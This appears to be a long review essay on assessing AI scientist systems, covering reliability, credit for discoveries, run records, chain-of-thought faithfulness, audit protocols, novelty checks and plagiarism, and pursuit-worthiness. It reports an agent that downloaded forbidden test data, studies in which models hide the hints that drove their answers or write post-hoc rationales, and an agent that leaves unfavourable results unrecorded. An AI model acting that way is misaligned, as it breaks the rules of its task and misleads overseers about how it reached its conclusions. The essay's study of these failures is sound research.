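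A real system's record is harder to interpret than an oracle's. Duede (2022) argues that past success alone, which he calls "brute inductive considerations", can't justify relying on deep learning models. A good record on old cases is informative about a new case only if the new case is similar in the ways that matter. Mo cites a 2025 analysis of 74 structures of receptors, the proteins through which cells receive signals. AlphaFold 3 predicted the receptors' overall shape accurately but was often wrong about where other molecules attach to them. A drug designer who relied on the program's general reputation could have made an expensive mistake.

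In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2025) defends a version of reliabilism that allows for such errors. Rathkopf argues that we should assess the whole workflow around a model, including the steps that catch or flag its mistakes. For example, AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a fixed structure for part of a protein that has none, but it also gives each part of its prediction a confidence score. Its developers checked, on proteins outside the training data, that low scores identified the parts without a fixed structure. Biologists can therefore treat those parts with caution without tracing the error to particular weights. The method works because biologists already knew that some parts of proteins lack a fixed structure. Rathkopf accepts that a reliable workflow may be impossible to build where scientists lack comparable knowledge.

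AI scientist systems often work on questions where their reliability is hard to establish. AlphaFold's reliability is easier to check because it performs one kind of task repeatedly, and laboratories have measured many structures to compare with its predictions. Fujimura's agent chose a different question in each run, so a correct answer to one is little evidence that it will answer the next correctly, and a new base model may behave differently from the old one. Reliability also depends on whether a system changes its conclusions when the evidence goes against them, which a score for correct answers may not measure. Reliabilism gives a good reason to reject the claim that opaque systems can never justify anything. For now, though, it supports trusting them with narrow, repeated tasks that people have checked many times, and offers much less support for trusting their conclusions about new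 questions.

### Credit for a discovery

Some philosophers deny that AI systems can make discoveries, because they lack competence in a field, awareness of their own limits or broad knowledge. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reply that human discoverers sometimes lack these too. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, noticed a regular signal in a radio telescope's readings that she couldn't explain. Others helped establish that the signal came from a new kind of star, a pulsar, but she is rightly credited with the discovery. Duede and Friedman propose that making a discovery means revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge.

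Duede and Friedman's main AI example is a packing problem. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before anyone knows the size of the next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. One standard rule puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least room. Researchers had a language model write alternative rules, and an ordinary program tried each rule on a sequence of items, rejected invalid packings and counted the bins. The best rules went back into the model's prompt. After about a million rounds, this process produced a new rule that packs bins tightly but avoids leaving gaps too small to use. Duede and Friedman credit the AI system with the discovery.

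Even if they are right, the credit adds nothing to the case for the rule. The evidence that the rule works is the number of bins it uses, which anyone can recount and which would be the same wherever the rule came from. The credit itself depends on the count, because without the count nobody could tell whether the system had bridged a gap or just written another plausible rule.

Duede and Friedman think the abilities that AI systems lack serve a purpose in science. Researchers who have to explain why their findings matter filter out some of the unimportant ones before asking colleagues to spend time on them. If AI systems can make discoveries but can't explain why they matter, scientific institutions will need another way to filter them.

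## What can be inspected, from model weights to research records

To find out where an AI scientist system's idea came from, readers can inspect four things: the base model's internal computation, the scaffold's code and prompts, the run record, and the stated rationale. Someone tracing the rain idea in the bicycle project would learn something different from each, but might still not find out where it came from.

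### Four objects of inspection

When the base model wrote the rain idea, it used its weights to turn the prompt into a long series of numbers, called activations. Whatever made it write about rain and not school holidays happened in those numbers. Anyone with the weights can record every activation, but they aren't labeled. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern that stands for something specific, such as whether the model is about to answer yes or no, by comparing many prompts that led to each answer. Finding out why the model wrote about rain is harder, because nobody has a list of possible origins to compare. For many of the strongest models, outsiders can't try because the companies don't release the weights.

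The scaffold's code would show that it asked for a dozen ideas and looked up related papers for each. Its prompts might make the rain idea less surprising, for example if the company's request mentioned that a manager blames the weather for poor sales.

Many developers publish their scaffolds, but open-source code doesn't show where an idea came from, because the scaffold leaves the choice of idea to the base model. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) ran the idea-generating stage of The AI Scientist with two base models on 40 topics. AI judges rated the ideas from GPT-5.4 less original but more feasible than those from GLM-5.2, a difference that no one could have predicted from the scaffold's code. On a 10-point scale, GPT-5.4's ideas averaged 4.69 for originality and 7.90 for feasibility, while GLM-5.2's averaged 5.66 and 6.29.

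Running the code again doesn't recover the original choice either, because the model may choose differently the second time (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, *From Fluent to Verifiable*, 2026). The code also doesn't show what the model was trained on, so a reader can't tell whether the rain idea repeats a published analysis. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that while training data, transcripts and models stay closed, nobody can settle whether an AI system reasoned its way to a discovery or reproduced someone else's argument without credit.

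The run record covers what happened on one occasion. It would contain the other eleven ideas, the literature searches and the crash over time zones, and would show whether the agent tried three days of rainfall, then a week, before it settled on one. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a public dataset of such records, notes that existing benchmarks for these systems score only the final output and discard the process. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) urges developers to keep thorough logs because the process can contain faults that are not visible in the finished paper.

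A good record can also help researchers repair a fault. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to predict the effects of protein mutations without access to the test data. Its record showed that it had downloaded the test data anyway, and in which round of research. The team restored the state saved before that round, blocked the download and reran the research from there.

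The run record contains only the base model's inputs and outputs, and sometimes not all of those. Recent models write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw version. After an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in mathematics, the company released a summary of the model's chain of thought that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. The run record of a system built on such a model may likewise lack the most detailed account of how an idea developed.

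The stated rationale is the shortest of the four and the easiest to understand. It is useful because it suggests what to test next. For example, if commuters who switched to the bus take a day to switch back, buses should be fuller than usual on a dry day after rain. But this explanation might have had nothing to do with why the model proposed the idea.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

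A rationale can be plausible, meaning that readers find it convincing, without being faithful to what produced the output. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model that writes plausible reasons deserves credit for generating a rationale, but not for explaining the decision. Human ratings can easily miss the difference. In the evaluation of *HypER* (2025), a system that derives hypotheses from chains of related papers, raters judge whether the rationale is coherent and whether the research idea follows from it. A rationale the model made up after choosing the idea could pass both tests.

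Researchers usually can't observe what caused an answer, so one way to test faithfulness is to plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a suggestion from the user, that pointed to a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Over 41,832 runs, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. Young also reports that in an earlier study with the same kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

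These percentages are rough. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models were significantly more likely than other models to mention the cues that influenced them.

Using a keyword search, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only about 28.6% of their final answers. The rationale in a proposal or paper is part of the final answer, and companies tend to withhold the chain of thought. If the manager's remark about the weather led to the rain idea, the model may well acknowledge this in the hidden chain of thought but write only about commuters in the proposal.

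Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If research systems behave the same way, they will be least likely to acknowledge the most helpful sources, such as a paper that already contained the idea.

Other experiments measure when a model settles on its answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted a model after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the answer changed in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote about 760 more tokens (words or parts of words) on average. When the task was to select a tool, as agents often do, the answer almost never changed.

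The experiment shows that a long argument ending in a conclusion may not be how the model reached that conclusion. The reasoning could still have been useful when the answer stayed the same, because the model could have been checking that answer. A version that stopped early saved about 500 tokens per question and lost 2% in accuracy, so the extra text improved accuracy slightly.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found more direct evidence in the activations. They gave five small models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. For each model, they took the activations just before the reasoning began and calculated the difference between the average for questions it went on to answer yes and the average for those it went on to answer no. They then used this difference to predict answers to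 new questions. On most tasks, given one question that the model would answer yes and one that it would answer no, they could identify which was which more than 90% of the time.

They then added the difference to the activations while the model was writing, to push it towards the wrong answer. The model often gave that answer and invented facts to support it, in one case writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The experimenters knew their intervention had caused the answer, but the written reasoning gave a different, false explanation.

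The results were weaker for logical deduction, where the models needed to write out their reasoning to do well. The early activations ranked pairs correctly only 69% to 88% of the time on this task, which suggests that the models worked out much of the answer as they wrote. Pushing the activations also rarely changed the answers of a model trained specifically for reasoning. Written reasoning therefore seems more likely to be faithful when the model can't get the answer without it.

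Researchers disagree about how far such findings apply to the strongest models. Quanta Magazine quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who says Apple's earlier critique of AI reasoning reflected a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 don't have. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks the text of a chain of thought may help a model find an answer without describing how the model found it. Everyone the magazine interviewed accepted that results from small open models may not hold for the latest ones. The experiments by Young, Datta and Cox also used tasks whose answers are easy to compare, such as multiple-choice questions, whereas a research idea is one of very many the model could have proposed.

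Still, they are reason enough to think the model may have composed the commuter story after the fact. The story's fluency is almost no evidence of where the idea came from. A better way for the company to find out whether the manager's remark mattered would be to generate ideas a hundred times each with and without the remark in the prompt, and compare how often rain comes up. This would measure the remark's influence without relying on the model's account, though it wouldn't explain how the remark had its effect.

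### Recording the steps that lead to an idea

Another approach makes the model build its ideas in steps that software can check and record. In CAR, a system developed by Yu and colleagues, a language model reads up to 20 papers and turns their problems, methods and findings into a network. A second model develops an idea by applying four operations to the network. One operation joins two unconnected items through a new third item. In the bicycle project, the model might join "rainfall" to "hires on the following day" through "slow return to old habits". The software rejects the step if the network already links the two items or contains the third. It records accepted and rejected steps, and the model lists the items from the literature that its final proposal builds on.

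A reader could follow the rain idea through this list more easily than through a paragraph of rationale. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the list doesn't establish that the idea depended on the steps. The instructions call for at least three accepted operations before a proposal, so a model could choose rain immediately and then carry out three operations that lead to it. The operations also didn't consistently produce better ideas than free revision, so the main reason to use them is the record they leave.

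### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP). Unlike CAR, whose record ends with the proposal, HEP also covers what happens when the agent tests the proposal. It gives the agent a registry of hypotheses and seven tools for using it. Each hypothesis has an entry with a statement, a testable prediction, a history and a belief, which is the probability the agent currently assigns to the hypothesis being true.

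The registry is append-only, so the agent can add events but can't change or delete old ones. The software also links each event to the previous one with a hash, a short code computed from the data, so anyone who checks the hashes can detect later alterations. A hypothesis may be new, inspired by another, a refinement of an earlier one or a combination of several. The agent can refine or merge a hypothesis only after attaching evidence to it or reaching a verdict on it.

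A belief can change only when the agent attaches evidence that passes a validation check. For a computed result, the agent must certify that the method was adequate and the result valid, and give its grounds. If it doesn't, the registry keeps the evidence but doesn't change the belief. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its belief in the hypothesis is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if that belief is at most 0.2. If it can't test a hypothesis further, it can mark it as dormant and give a reason.

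Suppose the agent in the bicycle project registers the rain hypothesis with a prior, or initial belief, of 0.5. Including yesterday's rainfall reduces the forecasting error in one city, and the agent raises its belief to 0.7. The other two cities show no improvement, and it lowers the belief to 0.4. The agent could not register either verdict now, but it might register a narrower hypothesis, that the effect occurs only in cities with frequent buses. A reader could see from the dates that this hypothesis came after the mixed result, and that the same three cities can't serve as a fresh test of it.

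Takahara and Mizoguchi tried HEP on three materials science questions about which crystal structures a computer model of the forces between atoms favours for a family of compounds, and why. In one run, the agent registered sixteen hypotheses and eventually merged the best into a rule with a belief of 0.97. The registry also kept the failures. In another task, the agent gave a textbook-style explanation a prior belief of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 based on the evidence. Its belief in a refined version fell from 0.58 to 0.18. A finished paper might omit both explanations, although they show why the agent looked elsewhere.

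They also compared an agent using HEP with a planning agent that makes a plan, carries it out and revises it. Both agents had the same goal, base model and computational tools, and each did three runs. The planning agent spent 83% of its recorded research steps on tests and made no explicit belief updates. The HEP agent followed a piece of evidence with a belief update 78% of the time.

This difference comes partly from how the comparison was set up. HEP's tool for attaching evidence prompts the agent for an updated belief, and the planning agent had no such tool. It may have taken its results into account without writing down a probability. The comparison still shows that HEP produced a record of beliefs and planning alone didn't, but it measured how the agents spent their steps, not how often their conclusions were right.

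The beliefs are also less objective than their decimals make them seem, because HEP doesn't require the agent to calculate them by Bayes' rule. Under that rule, the odds after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the odds start even and the result is three times more likely under the rain hypothesis, the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. In HEP, the agent instead writes down a new number with an explanation, which may be no more faithful than any other rationale. The agent also certifies its own evidence, although Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that an independent auditor could do this instead.

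Across the three tasks, every hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 ended up supported. The agent may have been good at recognising strong hypotheses, or it may not have tested its favourites severely enough, and the registry doesn't show which. Merged hypotheses are a particular worry because their average prior was 0.81, already above the threshold for support. They did build on earlier evidence, but the threshold is a weak safeguard when a hypothesis starts above it.

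The record also depends on what the agent puts in it. In one run with GPT-4.1, an older model, the agent registered three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached any of the results. Stronger models used the registry more fully, but even a strong model could test a week of rainfall and leave an unfavorable result unattached. An auditor would notice only by comparing the registry with the rest of the run record.

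### Tracing claims to their evidence

Most readers of a paper want to know what supports a particular sentence, and a complete history of the run may not show this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on the records that agents leave, separates two kinds of provenance. Execution provenance records everything that happened in a run and how the steps depended on one another. Evidence tracing records which material supports or contradicts each claim. If the agent in the bicycle project had saved a false note that buses run free on the day after rain, the note might have caused it to propose the rain idea. The note would then belong in the execution provenance, but because it was false, it wouldn't support any claim. The survey also found little reporting of records that reveal tampering, as HEP's linked codes are meant to do.

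Rasheed and colleagues explain why logs of an agent's actions are a poor substitute for evidence tracing. A log may show that the agent retrieved a paper on rain and cycling, but not which passage supports the claim about the following day. Search tools make the problem worse because they often find papers by similar topic, and a paper that refutes the rain effect uses much the same words as one that confirms it. Rasheed and colleagues propose judging research agents by how many claims are linked to evidence, whether that evidence supports them, whether the report discloses contradictions, and how much effort it takes to check.

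Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, comes close to meeting the first of these standards. Given a goal and a dataset, it works for up to 12 hours, running about 42,000 lines of code and reading about 1,500 papers. Every statement in its reports cites either a publication or a notebook, a file containing code and its results. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tested the accuracy of 102 statements from three reports by asking expert scientists to check each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

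The experts found 79.4% of the statements accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements from data analysis (47 of 55) and 82.1% for statements from the literature (23 of 28), but only 57.9% for those that combined or interpreted the two (11 of 19). The last figure is especially uncertain because the sample is small, but a lower rate makes sense there. A reader can use a notebook to confirm that a number is right, but an interpretation may go beyond anything in the notebook or the cited paper. *Kosmos* describes a study of how cooling protects the brains of mice, in which the system concluded that certain molecules were being recycled and not made from scratch. A reader could follow the link to the analysis, but the data gave only the amounts of each molecule at one point in time. Ruling out new production would have required measurements over time.

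The test assessed the statements but not their links, so a statement judged true could still cite the wrong notebook. It also provides little evidence about the hypotheses that Kosmos proposes for further study. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three of these hypotheses in radiation biology and found that one was supported, while another did no better than noise.

Links are also less useful when they lead to records that are hard to navigate. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a Kosmos project on classifying stars, altered half of them to make the results look better, and gave the claims and Kosmos's records to AI auditors. One alteration raised the share of stars with a certain kind of measurement from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors caught it, because the summary pointed to a different file for the true figure. Auditors did better with the records of DiscoveryAgent,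 the team's own system, which stores each question with its report and the code as it stood at the time. The team had an interest in that outcome, but the missed alterations show how auditors can overlook errors even when the record contains the evidence.

### Xcientist and claim drift

A claim can also stop matching the evidence because the study changes. Xcientist is a research harness, software that coordinates the agents and checks their work, and its developers call this problem claim drift. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an unresolved mismatch between a claim the system presents as supported and the sources, code or experiments behind it. Changing the design is not drift if the system updates the claim to match.

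They look for drift in the links from evidence to idea, from idea to implementation, and from experiment to claim. In the bicycle project, the first link would fail if the proposal cited a study of tourists as evidence about commuters. The second would fail if the code used today's rainfall instead of yesterday's, and the third would fail if the paper announced a general effect after finding one in a single city.

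Xcientist tries to prevent these failures with an evidence graph and validation contracts. The graph stores passages from nearly 50,000 computer science papers, along with their methods and the conditions under which they got their results. The system consults the graph when it forms an idea and when it plans the test. A validation contract states in advance what an experiment must compare and which files it must produce. A separate agent checks the results before the project moves on. In a traffic-forecasting project, for example, the plan was to add a correction to an existing model, but the first version replaced the model altogether and performed worse. Later versions restored the model and changed only the correction. If the system had reported the first version's result under the original description, the description would not have matched the method tested.

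To measure drift, Wang, Li and colleagues audited the records of Xcientist and three other systems on three computational tasks. The drift rate is

(D + U) / N

where D is the number of confirmed mismatches, U is the number of claims that the auditors couldn't verify from the records, and N is the number of claims checked. For the link from idea to implementation in one task, Xcientist had no mismatches and two unverifiable claims out of 49, which gives 4.1%. Its rates across the three tasks and three kinds of link ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, and were lower than those of every other system in all nine comparisons.

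Most of this advantage came from U. The team then used a stronger AI model with web access to search for the missing evidence. The table totals the results for each system, counting a claim once for each kind of link it needed.

| System | Links checked | Mismatches at first | Unverifiable at first | Mismatches after the wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xcientist | 362 | 3 | 26 | 4 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 9 |
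| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 16 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 23 |

At first, EvoScientist and Xcientist had about the same rate of confirmed mismatches, just under 1%. After the wider search, EvoScientist's rate was about 8% and Xcientist's was about 1%, so poor records had hidden real errors. But of the 172 links that the auditors couldn't verify in the other three systems, 113 were sound, so a missing record is a reason to look further rather than assume the claim is false.

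The audit is limited because Xcientist's developers ran it, each system was judged on different claims, and the team didn't test whether the graph or the contracts caused the difference in results. People who reviewed 20 of the links did not keep the automated verdict for six, mostly because they recovered evidence that the auditors had lacked.

Even a perfect score would not show where the rain idea came from. The link from evidence to idea holds if the cited study really found that commuters are slow to return to their bicycles, whether the model found the study before or after proposing the idea.

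## Whether an idea is new and where it came from

A proposal can cite every study accurately and still repeat an idea published years ago. AI scientist systems usually check for this themselves before they run any experiments. In two evaluations from early 2025, these checks passed many old ideas as new, mainly, it seems, because the software never found the earlier papers.

### Three senses of novelty

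An idea can be new to the person who asked for it. If the bicycle company's manager has never heard that rain reduces the next day's hires, the idea may be useful to the manager even if transport researchers have known about the effect for decades. In a stricter sense, an idea is new only if nobody has published it. In the strictest sense, it must also be more than a routine recombination of published parts, such as a well-known method applied to one more dataset.

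Evaluations mostly try to measure whether an idea is new to the literature, but they can end up measuring whether it is new to the user. Gottweis and colleagues asked experts to give the highest novelty ratings to hypotheses that, to the experts' knowledge, nobody had published in any form, and to give lower ratings to existing proposals with minor changes. The co-scientist's average novelty rating was 3.64 out of 5. The raters were the users who had set the research goals, so the rating partly reflects how much of the literature they knew.

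KIRA6 was one of the compounds the co-scientist suggested for treating acute myeloid leukaemia. Researchers had already explored blocking KIRA6's target protein in this cancer, but not with KIRA6 itself. According to Gottweis and colleagues, the system's own review cited this earlier work and rated the hypothesis moderately novel. That rating seems about right, because nobody had published the exact proposal, but trying another inhibitor of a known target is fairly routine. A literature search can't settle whether a step is routine, because that depends on how hard people in the field would have found it.

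### How automated checks work

The usual novelty check is a keyword search followed by a language model's judgment. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, describe a fairly thorough version, which Si and colleagues built into a program that generates research proposals. A language model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, reads the results and writes more queries until it has found 100 papers or done ten rounds. It keeps the ten papers it scores as most relevant, compares the proposal with each, and discards the proposal if any is substantially similar. This removes only about 1% of proposals.

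Other checks search by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. A common measure of how close two lists a and b are is

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. With lists of only two numbers, such as (3, 4) for the rain idea and (4, 3) for an old paper, the similarity would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. OpenScholar, an academic search system, stores embeddings of 237 million passages from 45 million papers. A high similarity may only mean that two texts share a topic, so a language model or a person still has to compare the ideas.

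An old idea can pass a novelty check. Suppose a 1998 paper, "Meteorological persistence in urban cycle counts", reported that wet weather reduces cycle traffic for two days. A search for "bike share" and "rainfall lag" could easily miss it. An embedding search might find it, but the abstract may mention only the general effect of weather, with the next-day effect in a table near the end. The judge would then read ten abstracts, see no match and declare the rain idea novel.

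### Old ideas in new words

Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts in natural language processing to presume that 50 AI-generated research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four sample proposals from Si and colleagues, and ten sample papers from the first version of The AI Scientist. The experts gave a score of 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and a 4 if a significant portion of it came from two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed those papers' authors to ask whether they agreed.

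The authors confirmed a score of 5 for seven documents and 4 for five, together 24% of the 50 documents. Including the cases where the team couldn't reach the authors, the share rises to 36%. The experts judged only two documents completely original.

One document that scored 5, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to estimate how uncertain a language model is. It matched a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues, "Generating with Confidence", part by part. What the proposal called a "resonance graph" was the paper's weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. Lin and colleagues confirmed the match. The program's own search-based check had missed it, and so had the experts who rated the proposal for Si and colleagues, probably because their task was to judge novelty and feasibility, not to look for a source.

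The 24% could be too high or too low. Experts who expect plagiarism may see it too readily, and in four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more, although the final figures take this into account. But the experts also had limited time and may have missed some sources. They didn't assess any human proposals, so we don't know whether a graduate student's proposals would have done better. A match also doesn't prove copying. The model may have learned the method from the earlier paper during training or arrived at it independently, but in either case the method was already in the literature.

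Gupta and Pruthi also tested which part of an automated check fails. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When a language model received both a proposal and its source, it recognised the match about 89% of the time. When it had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, the rate fell to 51.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 68.5% for GPT-4o. OpenScholar and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals the team gave them. The main difficulty was therefore finding the source paper, even though these proposals should have been easy cases because each came from a single source.

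An AI scientist system can label an idea novel even when it has already been published under the same name. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first version of The AI Scientist with GPT-4o on the problem of saving energy in recommender systems, programs that suggest films or products. The system generated ten ideas and labelled them all novel, along with two seed ideas the team had supplied. One of the ten was micro-batching, an established technique that splits training examples into small groups. One of the seed ideas, e-fold cross-validation, had already appeared in papers under that name. Semantic Scholar listed those papers, but the system's own paper on e-fold cross-validation didn't cite them.

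Beel and colleagues used only one topic, one dataset and one template. In earlier trials, the system had sometimes rejected ideas as unoriginal. They also acknowledge that some of the ideas may have been new to the field of recommender systems, which would make them routine recombinations rather than copies. Both evaluations tested software and models from 2024. The version of The AI Scientist published in *Nature* in 2026 searches the literature while it forms an idea, and newer models probably write better queries, so current systems may well accept fewer old ideas as new. But readers still can't tell from a verdict of "novel" alone whether the idea is new or the search failed to find earlier work.

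### How far ideas move from their starting papers

Even an unpublished idea may stay close to what people already study. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured this for 219,655 AI-generated ideas. They grouped papers that cite the same earlier work into 155 research areas across 12 fields. They then gave an agent sets of five related papers from an area and asked for a new idea based on each set. They compared five ways of generating ideas, including versions of The AI Scientist and the co-scientist, and used five base models. All but the simplest method could search for more papers, but only those available when the original five came out.

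Within an area, AI ideas were closer to each other than human papers were, with an average distance (one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings) of 0.554 compared with 0.599. The AI ideas were also closer to their seed papers, with an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the seeds. A language model compared each idea with its five seed papers and found a new research question in only 10.5% of the ideas but a new method in 90.4%.

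These percentages are weak evidence of how new the ideas were to the literature, because a method only had to be absent from five papers to count as new. They do suggest that the agents mostly kept the question and looked for another way to answer it, as a lot of routine research does.

The gap in distance from the seed papers may be exaggerated. Any human paper that cited one of the five seeds counted as a follow-up, even if the citation was only in passing, so some follow-ups were probably about something else. Style may also explain part of the similarity among the AI ideas. Gupta and Pruthi found that a simple program could tell AI-written titles from human ones 94.2% of the time, which suggests that language models have habits of phrasing that could bring the embeddings of their ideas closer together.

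Of the five base models, GPT-5.4 produced the least varied ideas, even though it was stronger than the other four, which were fairly small open-weight models. The average distance between its ideas was 0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. Searching the literature seems to help agents move away from their seed papers, since the method without search stayed closest to them, at an average distance of 0.265.

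### The co-scientist's gene-transfer hypothesis

One of the best-known claims that an AI system produced a new scientific idea concerns phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage keeps its DNA in a head, or capsid, and many phages also have a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Some stretches of bacterial DNA spread by exploiting phages. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London studies one family of these, capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance.

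The group had discovered how cf-PICIs spread between bacterial species in experiments it hadn't yet published. According to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, cf-PICIs attach their own capsids to tails from unrelated phages. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so a different tail can give a cf-PICI access to a new species.

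According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, Penadés described the problem to the co-scientist in 2024, and within two days it returned five possible explanations, ranked by priority. Penadés and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that the top explanation matched their result. Gottweis and colleagues write that the system reached this explanation independently, with "only minimal background information".

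But that background contained most of the answer. It included a paper by the same group, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), which had shown that cf-PICIs make their own capsids and need only tails from phages. The team had seen the small capsids joined to a phage's tail under an electron microscope, and had found cf-PICIs in gram-positive and gram-negative bacteria, two broad and very different groups. The co-scientist still had to infer that a cf-PICI could use tails from different phages to reach new species.

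Penadés accepted much of this. In New Scientist's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, he said that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and credited the system with putting the bits together. Other AI systems the team tried didn't find the answer, and some failed even when they had the paper describing it. In an interview quoted in thinkmicrobe's *ay ay ay ai*, he said that the co-scientist's four lower-ranked hypotheses all made sense too, and that the group was now working on one it had never thought of.

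The people who asked the question already knew the top hypothesis, but nobody had published it, so the system probably couldn't have retrieved it whole. This makes the case better evidence of novelty than a failed literature search. It is harder to say whether the combination was routine. The step from stealing tails to stealing different tails looks small in hindsight, and people who already knew the answer chose the background material, which may have made it easier to find. Yet the other AI systems missed it, and Penadés and colleagues say the question took years to resolve by experiment. The hypothesis seems to be a good recombination that would have been useful to a laboratory that didn't yet have the answer.

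### What an idea inherits from its source

A proposal that leaves out Lin and colleagues denies them the credit they deserve for the method behind "Semantic Resonance". Attribution also affects what readers have reason to believe, because a source's evidence and errors also bear on any idea taken from it. Anyone who knew where the resonance proposal came from could have read how the method performed in 2023 before testing it again.

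Suppose the rain idea came from an old study whose authors accidentally logged evening hires under the next day's date. A wet evening would then seem to reduce the next day's hires. If the agent named the study, a reader could look it up and might spot the mistake. Otherwise, the idea would look like a new hypothesis, and if the company's own data had the same error, the experiment would appear to confirm it.

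Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the co-scientist could pass on erroneous or irreproducible findings in this way. It relies on open-access papers, so it may miss important work behind paywalls, and it has little access to failed experiments. They suggest developing agents that can trace a claim to a particular figure or dataset in a source.

Missing attribution can also make agreement among models look like stronger evidence than it is. If three base models all propose the rain effect, they may all have taken it from the same paper. Tang and Yang found that ideas from different base models were closer together than human papers in the same area (average distance 0.570 versus 0.599). Agreement among models is therefore probably weaker evidence than agreement among researchers working separately.

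The cf-PICI hypothesis drew on a source that contained both good evidence and a mistake. Experiments by Alqurainy and colleagues had already supported part of the hypothesis, that cf-PICIs need only a phage's tail. But at the time the group also thought that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and later discovered that they can also pick up loose tails outside cells. New Scientist suggests that the co-scientist may have found the right answer because it missed this supposed limit. If so, a system that followed its source more closely might have ruled the answer out.

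## When an untested idea is worth pursuing

An idea can be new and correctly attributed and still not be worth the months it would take to test. Philosophers of science use the term "pursuit-worthiness" for how much an untested idea deserves that time and money. The standard for pursuing an idea is lower than the standard for believing a result, but it is hard to judge whether an idea meets it. In the one large study that carried the ideas out, experts' ratings barely predicted how the projects would turn out. LLM judges agree only weakly with experts.

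### Value minus cost

Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, treat the decision to pursue an idea as a cost-benefit calculation. Pursuit can end with scientists accepting the idea, rejecting it or reaching no verdict. Each outcome has an epistemic value, which is how much it helps the scientists find out what they want to know, and a practical cost in time, labour and money. The expected epistemic value of pursuing an idea H is

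EEV(H) = V(accept) × P(accept) + V(reject) × P(reject) + V(no verdict) × P(no verdict)

where V is the value of an outcome and P is its probability if scientists pursue H. The expected practical cost, EPC(H), is the same sum with costs in place of values. The pursuit-worthiness of H is then

EEV(H) − EPC(H)

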